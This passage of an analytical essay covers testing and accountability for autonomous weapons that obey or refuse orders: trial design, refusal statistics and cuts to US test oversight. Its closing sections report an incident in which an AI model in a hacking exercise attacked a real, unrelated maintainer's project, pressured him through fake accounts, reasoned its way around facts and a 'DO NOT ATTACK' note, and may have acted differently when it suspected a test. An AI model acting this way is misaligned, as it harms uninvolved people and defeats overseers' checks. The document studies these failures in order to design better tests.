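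Filler replies that any such gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". The captain of an American warship is responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep in her cabin, and the navy relieves her of command for it. On this view, a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do shouldn't use it, and is to blame if she does. This is a persuasive case for ending a commander's career, but a weaker one for convicting her of a crime. Losing a command for something that happened while you slept is harsh but tolerable, whereas going to prison for it would be the injustice that Sparrow describes. *Warfare* (2026) also finds the operator a better candidate for blame than the tool, but concedes that it may seem unfair to blame whoever first decided to use a machine for its unpredictable actions.

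A weapon that can only block attacks, and that waits for a person's approval, mostly avoids Sparrow's case. It can behave unexpectedly only by not firing, so it can't bomb surrendering soldiers unless someone approves the attack. Part of the responsibility gap remains, because the person may approve based on what the software displays. Sparrow himself raises this problem with the example of a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft only as icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icons are wrong.

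### Whether a signature is enough

Arkin addresses the gap by having someone explicitly accept responsibility before the mission, through the responsibility advisor, so that there is no doubt about whom to ask when something goes wrong.

The obvious objection is that an operator can sign without understanding, and responsibility also depends on what a person knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who takes a colleague's lunch because he honestly believes it is his own. We would be much less inclined to blame him. An operator who signs before launch can't yet know about the playground. The operator may also not be signing freely, if declining the mission would damage their career.

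A signature can still make a person answerable for taking a risk, as the artillery officer is, though not guilty of a particular outcome they couldn't have foreseen. How answerable they are depends on how well they understood the risk.

An operator's override of a drone's refusal can be much better evidence of responsibility than a form signed before take-off, because the operator accepts liability later and for particular facts. If the drone reports twenty children beside the wall and the operator signs an override, the signature records both things that Slavkovik and colleagues require, knowledge of the violation and acceptance of liability.

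### Who answers for what

The three designs distribute responsibility differently in two hypothetical cases, assuming that each design requires a person to approve the attack. In the first, the strike goes ahead and kills the children. In the second, the playground is empty, but the drone mistakes some sacks for children and refuses to strike, and the launcher shoots down the rescue helicopter.

| Design | Wrongful strike kills civilians | False refusal costs soldiers' lives |
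|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | The operator who approved it, and the commander if the limits were careless | Cannot happen, though an operator may wrongly hold fire and answer for it |
| Veto | The operator, and whoever approved a check that missed the children | Whoever chose the veto and set its rules; the operator has an excuse |
| Refusal with override | If forced through, the people who signed the override; if the check missed the children, as for a veto | The operator, if there was time and good reason to override; otherwise as for a veto |

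Responsibility is clearest when the weapon never refuses an order. It isn't always assigned fairly, since an operator with poor information and ten seconds to decide may be blamed for faults in the system.

A weapon's power to veto strikes makes wrongful strikes rarer if it works, but makes it harder to assign blame for those that remain. The operator can say that the weapon was supposed to catch the error, and its makers can say that the operator was supposed to check the target. A military can limit this problem by stating in advance that the lack of a veto is never evidence that a target is lawful, so the operator has the same duty to check before approving a strike as they would if the weapon had no veto.

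A veto creates its own responsibility gap when the drone wrongly refuses a lawful strike. The operator ordered the strike but could not make it happen. The operator is not to blame under either the traditional principle or Frankfurt's, because the drone's refusal was the only reason nothing fired. The programmers may have written a sensible rule, and the officers who approved it may have accepted a known rate of error. The helicopter crew's families would then learn that everyone had acted reasonably. Sparrow writes that the relatives of enemies killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and these families are surely entitled to the same.

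However, somebody chose the veto and can answer for that choice. To do so, they would need to have estimated beforehand how often it would wrongly refuse and how much harm that would cause in a fight like this one. They would not have escaped blame by choosing the other design. Filler argues that commanders who prefer a predictable system to a more discriminating one also accept avoidable harm.

If the operator can override the drone's refusal, the crew's lives depend partly on whether the operator is willing to do so. Letting the refusal stand is safer for the operator's career, because the operator can point to the drone's message. An operator who overrides it takes formal responsibility for what follows, and lawyers will read the record. Some operators will therefore let a refusal stand even when they believe it is wrong. A military that wants operators to use the override has to investigate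 unchallenged false refusals as seriously as overrides that went wrong.

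## Testing a weapon that never refuses

If a weapon never refuses, its military has no refusals to investigate. Testing the weapon alone won't show whether it is ethical either, since by design it attacks whatever its operator tells it to. Its defenders can still claim that people using it carry out no more unlawful or mistaken attacks than people using existing weapons, and a trial could disprove that claim.

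The trial therefore has to test the operator and the weapon together. Operators may overlook the playground on a crowded screen even if the drone's camera is excellent, and a crew with time to look may do well with a cruder drone. Devitt likewise treats a human and a machine working together as a team whose trustworthiness evaluators can judge.

The claim sets a modest standard. If existing weapons often kill civilians by mistake, an obedient weapon could meet that standard and still kill many of them. A trial also can't show whether cheaper attacks would lead commanders to order more of them, because the experimenters decide how many orders to give.

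### Mixing bad orders with good ones

A trial might randomly assign 600 trained operators to three equal groups. The first uses an existing remotely piloted drone, the second uses the autonomous weapon without warnings, and the third uses the same weapon with warnings. Over several weeks, officers playing headquarters send each operator 80 strike orders, and the operator decides whether to pass each one on to the weapon.

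Of the 80 orders, 76 are lawful, two are mistaken and two are unlawful. A mistaken order might overlook the children beside the yard, and an unlawful one might knowingly target soldiers who have just laid down their weapons. A higher share of bad orders would produce results faster, but operators who saw one every few minutes would start looking for them.

A trial with only lawful orders would measure how often the weapon misses or hits the wrong vehicle, which is worth knowing. It would not show whether anyone would stop an unethical strike, because a conscientious crew would carry out every order in the trial, and so would a crew willing to bomb a school.

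Operators must not be able to tell the kinds of order apart in advance. If every mistaken order used an old photograph, operators would learn to distrust old photographs. One remedy is to build scenes in pairs with the same launcher, wording and light, but with children in only one. Each operator would see only one version. Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people know something only if their belief would change if the facts did. If operators fire equally often in both versions, they are not responding to the children, even if they fire rarely.

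Pairs also help separate knowledge from luck. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier correctly infers that someone is a civilian from the fact that Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. But that organisation treats fighters too, so the soldier is right by luck.

The tests have to vary the time pressure as it would vary in war. Some launchers should stay in place until evening, and others should be 90 seconds from firing. Some shifts should be long and dull, and on some runs the radio link should fail just after launch.

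Even a good trial can't measure how often officers at war would give a criminal order, though it can measure how often operators go along with one. The operators also know that nobody will die, which could make them more careless, or they could be more careful because someone is watching.

### Who scores the attacks

Lawyers who work for neither the manufacturer nor the command that wants the weapon should score each decision without knowing which weapon the operator used. They need a record of what the operator could see, because the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. They should separately record whom the strike would have killed, since a reasonable mistake can still kill children. If two lawyers disagree about proportionality, the published results should show the disagreement.

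The scorers also have to count lawful strikes that operators failed to carry out. Otherwise a group that never fired would get a perfect score.

Trials should also count some lawful attacks separately. Devitt retells a story from Scharre's *Army of None* in which a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team in Afghanistan and radioed its position to the Taliban. The team did not target her, but an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. In a trial scored only on legality, killing her would count as a success.

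### How often operators heed a warning

The third group shows whether warnings help. In the second group, the weapon should record, but not display, every warning it would have given, so that researchers can compare similar cases with and without a warning. They could also split the third group between a weapon that waits for confirmation and one that fires unless the operator cancels in time.

The share of bad orders that the weapon carries out depends on three numbers: the share of bad orders that it flags (*q*), the share of those warnings that operators heed (*h*), and the share of unflagged bad orders that operators catch by themselves (*u*). It equals *q*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*). The figures below are invented, but they show why a trial must measure all three.

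| Situation | Flagged (*q*) | Heeded (*h*) | Caught unaided (*u*) | Bad orders that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0% | – | 60% | 40% |
| Warnings, and operators stay alert | 70% | 90% | 60% | 19% |
| Warnings, and operators stop looking for themselves | 70% | 90% | 20% | 31% |
| The same, and operators dismiss half the warnings | 70% | 50% | 20% | 59% |

In the last row, the warnings are worse than having none. That is an extreme case, but it could happen if most warnings were false and operators learned to dismiss them. The trial should therefore also count warnings about lawful orders, and check whether operators heed fewer warnings in the last week than in the first.

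Testers should report the results for mistaken and unlawful orders separately, because a warning gives no new information to an operator who already knows that the soldiers have surrendered. It may still make the operator hesitate.

### How many trials are enough

An obedient weapon should never fail at some functions, such as obeying a hold-fire order it receives or staying inside the area its commander set. For these functions, testers can run many trials and calculate what they could conclude if the weapon never failed.

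If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore still about 1 in 100.

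Failures raise the number of trials needed:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

Testers must set the number of trials in advance. If they keep testing until the record looks good enough, the 95 per cent confidence level is no longer valid. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since a force that gave 5,000 hold-fire orders could expect about five to fail.

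The bound is less useful for the operators' decisions, because no large group of people will catch every bad order. In Skitka's experiment, even the students without a computer aid missed about 3 per cent of events. For operators, the comparison between groups matters more than whether a group makes no mistakes.

If operators in both groups pass on 20 per cent of bad orders, about 800 independent bad orders per group would give an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new weapon is less than five percentage points worse. The trial described above has 800 per group, but they aren't fully independent, because a careless operator is likely to be careless all four times. If the correlation between one operator's results were 0.2, those 800 orders would be equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the trial would need roughly 320 operators per group instead of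 200.

Five percentage points is also a wide margin. Ruling out a difference of one point would take 25 times as many orders, so a military that chooses a margin is partly deciding how many extra deaths to risk.

### Why simulated runs count for less

No military is likely to conduct 30,000 live attacks as a test. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible". The office therefore supports using simulations, as long as testers keep checking the simulations' predictions against physical tests.

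A computer can simulate 30,000 attacks overnight, but the 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials. Suppose testers build 30 simulated streets and run 100 variations of each, changing the wind and the launcher's position. If the weapon's software fails to detect children in the deep shade of one street, it will probably fail in most variations of that street. With a correlation of only 0.1 between runs on the same street, the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones. If the weapon made no errors in those runs, the upper bound on its error rate would therefore be roughly 1.1 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent calculated from 3,000 independent trials.

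The runs also don't represent combat. The testers choose the streets in the simulator, but in a war the enemy helps choose where the fighting happens. An enemy who learns that the camera works poorly in shade will put launchers in the shade, and the failure rate will rise although the software hasn't changed. More runs won't show what the drone does in situations nobody has simulated, such as when children are under an awning.

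Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. If a simulated drone ignores a hold-fire order, engineers can fix the fault, provided it lies in the drone's software and not in the simulator. A sensible programme would search for failures in huge numbers of simulations, then stage the worst cases with real hardware and operators. The 3/*n* bound would apply only to trials that testers had drawn independently from the conditions they expected in use.

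### Legal reviews of new weapons

The law already requires many states to examine a weapon before they use it. When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't require the state to publish the result.

In Devitt's summary, these reviews assess whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it can discriminate between combatants and non-combatants, and whether its users can control its effects. A rifle passes, although people have committed many crimes with rifles. An obedient drone could pass on similar grounds if its operator can direct it at a lawful target and limit the damage, regardless of how often operators would actually do so.

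For an autonomous weapon, however, the two are harder to separate, because the weapon itself helps tell a launcher from a school bus. A reviewer can't judge whether it discriminates well enough without knowing how often it makes mistakes, and in which surroundings. The trial would supply those figures and could support a conditional approval, such as one that allowed the drone in open country but not in towns. Devitt wants Article 36 reviews of such weapons to be "systematic, expedient, and evaluable", and measured error rates would help make them so.

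The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own policy has a similar requirement. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive on human judgement, requires legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before the forces receive it.

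### What American policy asks of testers

The directive also requires testers to use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. These rules apply however the military buys the weapon, and the waiver for urgent needs doesn't cover them.

In some respects the directive comes close to the trial described above. It counts human error and poor interaction between people and machines as causes of failure, so testers can't excuse a bad result by blaming the operator. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that its capabilities, screens and controls, doctrine and training have "been demonstrated to allow" operators to use it in accordance with the law of war. But showing that operators can use a weapon lawfully is a weaker requirement than showing how often they do. A demonstration in which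 a careful crew calls off one strike could arguably meet the directive's requirement.

The main failure the directive is meant to prevent is the "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. That definition covers the children whom nobody noticed, but it seems to leave out an officer's deliberate order to kill prisoners, because the officer intended to attack them. Testers who counted only unintended engagements could give a perfect score to a weapon that had carried out every criminal order, so the trial needs to include unlawful orders as well as mistaken ones.

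The directive gives no maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels", and assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Without a maximum rate, nobody can work out whether a test needs 300 trials or 30,000.

Software updates also make testing harder. The U.S. Department of Defense requires testing to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software can be reprogrammed quickly, which is useful when an enemy finds a new way to deceive it. Testers must then check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. But if the manufacturer retrains the software that recognises targets, 3,000 clean trials of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. A force that updates its drones every month can't repeat a trial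 lasting several weeks each time. It could run the full trial for major changes and repeat only the hardest scenes for minor ones, though someone independent would have to decide which changes were minor.

### Fewer people to check the tests

DOT&E, the office best placed to give that kind of independent judgement, has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in the field. It approves the operational test plans of major programmes and others on its oversight list, and evaluates the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any work that the law didn't require.

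*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also said the cuts increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A break in a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

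The size of the cut depends on the source. GAO's table of the office's authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 in January 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite the same audit for a fall from 126 to 30, in a letter to Hegseth published by the U.S. Senate (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) similarly reports a loss of nearly 100 posts.

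DOT&E's oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to GAO. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons. Staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. The directive would still require testing for an obedient drone bought this way, but DOT&E might never look at the results.

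Hegseth's order predicted that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year, and the auditors agreed that it had streamlined some processes. A smaller office could still insist on good trials for the few weapons that most need them. DOT&E already promotes the statistical design of experiments, so the methods wouldn't be new to it. But the office has lost the kind of staff it would need to plan a trial with hundreds of operators, watch it and question the results.

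It would also need different measures. DOT&E describes its task as determining whether systems are "operationally effective, suitable, survivable, and lethal". A tester could treat a strike on a school as a failure of effectiveness, but these criteria don't require anyone to score whether an attack was lawful. The office notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys can show that operators find the warnings annoying, but not how often they ignored a correct warning.

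Another office could help write measures of lawful and ethical use, but it is short of staff too. In 2022 the Pentagon gave it the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI, and by February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

The public can also see less of the results now. By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports.

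The armed forces still publicise some tests. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes an uncrewed combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A, firing an AIM-120 missile in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. The test followed a similar one with Anduril in July and precedes another event in December. A firing like this can show that the aircraft releases its missile properly, but not how operators respond to a bad order, because there are no civilians nearby to protect and no reason to call off the shot. Some military may have tested its own crews with bad orders and kept the results secret, and outsiders have one fewer way to find out now that the Pentagon's test reports are offline.

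## Testing a weapon that can refuse

A weapon that can refuse orders needs every test that one without that ability needs, because most of its orders will be lawful and it has to carry them out just as well. It also needs separate tests of whether it refuses unlawful orders and whether it wrongly refuses lawful ones, because it can do well on one and badly on the other. A drone that refused every order would never bomb a school, but it would also fail to defend a rescue helicopter under attack.

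### Five things to measure

Testers have to measure missed refusals, false refusals, obedience to hold-fire orders, whether overrides work, and how much time a refusal costs.

| Measure | How to test it | Acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed refusals | Give orders the weapon should refuse and count those it carries out | As low as the sensors allow; near zero for places marked on the map |
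| False refusals | Give lawful orders, including suspicious-looking ones, and count those it refuses | Low enough that operators take refusals seriously; near zero for a ship's defensive gun |
| Hold-fire orders | Send a stop at every stage of an attack, including during a refusal and after an override | Near zero |
| Overrides | Check that an authorised override works and that an unauthorised or expired one doesn't | Near zero in both directions |
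| Time | Record how long real crews take to get from a refusal to a final decision | Depends on how long the target will wait |

Testers can check for missed refusals by reusing the paired scenes from the trial of an obedient weapon. They should first send the orders straight to the weapon, so that an alert operator doesn't hide its mistakes, and then repeat the test with operators. The log should record whether the drone detected the children as well as whether it fired, because a drone that never detected them needs better perception, while one that detected them and fired anyway needs a different rule. *WARBENCH* separates these failures for language models, with one score for naming the legal constraint in a scenario and another for recommending an action that respects it.

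A weapon will sometimes fail to refuse an attack it should refuse, and nobody can bring such failures close to zero in general, because some children will always be hidden from it, for example under an awning. The operator is there partly to catch what the weapon misses. But where a written rule protects places marked on the map, such as hospitals, testers can run every marked place through the software and expect it to block every attack.

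The lawful orders in the test must include awkward ones, such as a night attack on a launcher beside an empty school. Testers must also distinguish a refusal from a breakdown or an empty fuel tank. An AI used to score thousands of simulated runs may miscount refusals. When FitzGerald and colleagues relied only on a language model to judge other models' answers, the questions triggered the judge's safety training, and it marked many complete answers as refusals. They fixed this by searching for typical refusal phrases first. Weapon testers would probably also need people to check a sample.

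Hold-fire orders need the strictest standard, because a drone that ignores one kills people someone was trying to spare. A weapon that can refuse orders also has more ways to violate a hold-fire order. In the single-switch design described earlier, the operator's stop turned into permission to fire once the governor changed the setting. A tester who pressed stop and moved on to the next trial would have missed this fault and passed the weapon. The test has to continue after the stop while the scene changes, for example as a child runs into the yard or smoke covers it.

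Some of this testing needs only a computer. The four signals in the earlier formulas (approval, the weapon's own check, the override and the stop) are each true or false, which gives 16 combinations and 240 possible changes between them. A computer can check them all in a moment, although some faults appear only after a longer sequence of changes. Radio links, switches and tired crews still need physical trials, and the 3/*n* rule requires a large number of them.

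An override can fail by blocking an authorised attack or by allowing an unauthorised one. If two officers authorise an attack and the drone still doesn't fire, it has a veto that nobody chose to give it. If the drone accepts a single officer's code, or yesterday's code, its ability to refuse protects nobody from a rogue officer. When a weapon is meant to have a veto, testers have to look for an override that isn't supposed to exist. They might give a skilled team a drone and a month to make it fire against its rules, perhaps through the port that mechanics use for repairs.

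The average time taken to settle a refusal can hide dangerous delays. Refusals might take 20 seconds to settle on average, but three minutes in one case out of twenty because the second officer is away from the desk. If the launcher is 90 seconds from firing, those slow cases would not be settled in time. The second officer should therefore work an ordinary shift during the trial rather than wait beside the console.

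### Why most refusals could be wrong

Even when a weapon is good at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones, most of the orders it refuses can be lawful. In an example with invented figures, operators give 10,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. For simplicity, orders based on a mistake count as unlawful. The weapon refuses 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 2 per cent of the lawful ones, which comes to 95 unlawful orders and 198 lawful ones.

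| | Refuses | Carries out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful orders | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All orders | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 refusals (32 per cent) are right. Lawful orders outnumber unlawful ones by 99 to 1, so refusing a small share of them still produces many wrong refusals, even though neither error rate looks bad by itself.

Operators would notice within weeks that about two refusals in three were wrong. Suppose they then override nine in ten refusals without distinguishing the right ones from the wrong ones. About 85 of the 95 correct refusals then fail to stop the attack. Including the five unlawful orders the weapon missed, about 90 of the 100 are carried out. The weapon detects 95 per cent of unlawful orders but prevents only about ten of them, and it still blocks about 20 lawful attacks.

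If a share *b* of orders are unlawful, and the weapon refuses a share *c* of those and a share *f* of lawful orders, then the share of refusals that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). This is more than half only if *f* is less than *bc* / (1 − *b*). With the figures above, most refusals are right only if the weapon refuses less than about 0.96 per cent of lawful orders (0.01 × 0.95 / 0.99).

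| Share of lawful orders refused | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 16% |
| 2% | 198 | 32% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% |
| 0.5% | about 50 | 66% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |

The threshold for false refusals falls as unlawful orders become rarer. In a force where only 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, false refusals would have to fall below about 0.1 per cent. A well-disciplined army therefore needs a more accurate weapon than a badly disciplined army does if its operators are to believe the refusals.

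This makes it easy to publish a misleading result. A manufacturer might test the same weapon on 1,000 unlawful orders and 1,000 lawful ones. The weapon would rightly refuse 950 of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 20 of the lawful ones, so the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that 98 per cent of its refusals were right. Testers may need such a mix to include enough unlawful orders, but they should report the two error rates separately and calculate what share of refusals would be right at the rate of unlawful orders expected in use.

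Showing that false refusals are below 1 per cent takes a fairly large test. Testers could give the weapon 2,000 independent lawful orders and pass it if it refused no more than 12. A weapon with a true rate of 1 per cent would then pass about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5 per cent about 79 per cent of the time.

There is nothing special about half, though. In the example, the weapon refuses roughly one order in 34. If checking each refusal took 90 seconds, the crews would spend about seven hours checking refusals over all 10,000 orders, which seems little time to spend to catch 95 unlawful attacks. The damage comes from operators who override without checking. If they still overrode nine in ten wrong refusals but only two in ten correct ones, 24 unlawful orders would go ahead instead of 90, with the same weapon.

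A trial should measure how often operators override correct refusals and how often they override mistaken ones. The difference between the two rates probably depends heavily on what the drone sends operators. If it refuses because it sees children, an operator can check a picture with the children outlined in a second, but a message that cites a rule by number doesn't help anyone decide. The trial should also compare how many bad orders operators pass on to a weapon that can refuse with how many they pass on to one that can't, since this would show whether relying on refusals makes them careless.

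### Refusals that an enemy provokes

An enemy could protect a launcher by making the drone refuse to attack, which may be easier than shooting the drone down. Fighters might paint a red cross on the launcher's shed, wave a white flag beside it, or keep the launcher parked in a busy market.

The false red cross and the market should be scored differently. If the shed contains only a launcher, the attack is lawful and refusing counts as a false refusal. If the market is full of real people, refusing may well be right, because the law generally requires attackers to count civilians even when the enemy uses them as shields. A real hospital from which fighters are shooting is harder to score. It can lose its protection, but normally only after a warning has been ignored. A drone that holds its fire and reports back has probably done the right thing at that stage, even if a strike would be lawful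 an hour later.

Human soldiers already face all of this. In many wars, fighters have faked surrenders, fired from protected buildings and hidden among civilians. The law forbids using civilians as shields or misusing the red cross. Soldiers who hold their fire in such cases are often doing what the law requires, and the enemy gains from it. Being tricked also makes soldiers suspicious, which can lead them to kill people who really are surrendering.

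Unlike soldiers, the drones in a fleet may all run the same software. A trick that works on one will probably work on all of them, and an enemy who captures a drone can practise on it in private. But one update could fix the whole fleet, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers unit by unit.

A test that leaves out such tricks gives a false refusal rate that holds only until the enemy learns how the weapon works. Suppose that in the earlier example the enemy provokes refusals of 5 per cent of the lawful orders, and the weapon refuses 2 per cent of the rest as before. Wrong refusals rise from 198 to about 683, and the share of refusals that are right falls from 32 to 12 per cent. Wrong refusals let launchers escape, and they also change how operators behave. Operators who see a fake red cross every day will override refusals faster, and sooner or later they will override one that was protecting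 a real clinic.

A military could give a team of its own people a copy of the weapon, several weeks and a small budget, and ask them to stop it from making lawful attacks. The results should include how much each trick cost and how long crews took to see through it. The team should also try the reverse, hiding civilians or protected signs so that the weapon attacks them, because an enemy might want pictures of such an attack. Crews flying existing drones should face the same tricks for comparison. If the new weapon refuses to attack 30 of 100 disguised targets and human crews leave 35 of them alone, the weapon was fooled slightly less often than the crews.

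Little published work exists on such tests. *WARBENCH* includes scenarios with human shields and with military targets beside protected sites, and a separate test gives models contradictory reports from sources that seem credible. The benchmark uses written descriptions, so it can show whether a model applies the rule about human shields correctly, but not whether a weapon can distinguish a human shield from a dummy through its camera.

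### Unlawful orders put to language models

Several recent studies have tested whether language models go along with breaches of the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent.

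The requests were openly criminal, but real ones may be less obvious. An officer is more likely to order a strike on "the building at these coordinates" than to ask for help killing civilians. A high score also means little without a count of false refusals. Some models that FitzGerald's team tested refused nearly anything violent, and such a model will do well on a test made up only of criminal requests.

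GPT-4o did worse when nobody asked it to break the law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o and two other models, from Google and Meta. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. The two studies measured different things, since a user proposed the crime in one and the models pursued their own side's goals in the other. But a weapon could face either situation, and GPT-4o's near-perfect refusals in the first would not have predicted its choices in the second.

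A model's size matters too, because a drone may have to carry its own computer. Of the nine models in *WARBENCH*, the small ones meant for limited hardware broke the law in nearly 70 per cent of cases, while the best closed models mostly complied. Performance also fell badly when the researchers compressed models by storing their weights less precisely, a common way of fitting them onto small machines. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models on 519 questions and also found large differences between them.

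Developers have since released much better models, so the rates are probably out of date, but the advice to testers still applies. They should test the compressed version that will fly, on the drone's own computer, rather than the full version in a data centre.

### What a model says and what it does

An accident in Britain shows why asking a weapon's software whether it would attack a school gives weak evidence of what it would do, although asking would be much cheaper than staging the attack.

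In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it had access to the real internet. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, all of them without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

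The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that such a model relies on during long tasks. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulator with no internet connection or asked it directly about the target.

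With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition worked far better than the facts had, but 3 in 25 would be a terrible failure rate for a hold-fire order, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. However, the command appeared in the model's own notes, next to statements that favoured attacking. An operator would normally give the order as a direct instruction, which might work better.

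When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, though they had no access to the training.

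Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But the result depended on the question's wording, and the gap was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while none of the other six did so in more than 8 per cent. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

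Some of this apparent rapid progress may be real, but Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models said so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models were better behaved or better at recognising a test. The trend seems to be continuing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own figures include signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

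### From a hacking exercise to a weapon

None of these rates applies to a drone. AISI tested general models on long hacking tasks, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other settings. The ethical governor could hardly fail in this way, because the same check that finds a rule against an attack also blocks it. The finding matters most for a weapon in which one general model both plans the attack and judges whether it is allowed.

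Suppose such a model controls the drone over the walled yard. Before approving the drone, officials ask the model whether it may fire next to an occupied playground, and it correctly says no. Weeks later, after two failed approaches and with the launcher about to move, it classifies the children as dummies and fires. This error would resemble treating a real programmer as part of an exercise, but it would be more plausible because the enemy does use dummies. Developers who train a weapon to recognize when the enemy is trying to provoke a refusal may also make it more likely to dismiss real civilians as dummies.

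A test for this would resemble the AISI replays. Testers would stop a simulated mission just before the shot, add evidence that the children were real, and compare the model's statements with its actions. The missions would need to be long and include setbacks, because a short quiz puts no pressure on the model to finish anything. Some missions should show the weapon several groups of dummies and then a group of children.

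Testers also need to know why a weapon held its fire. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, whereas several other models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. A drone that spares a school only because it has no clear shot will attack once it has one. Testers can check for this by removing the obstacle and running the scene again. The weapon's own explanation is not enough. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered the incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, without depending on a model's explanation.

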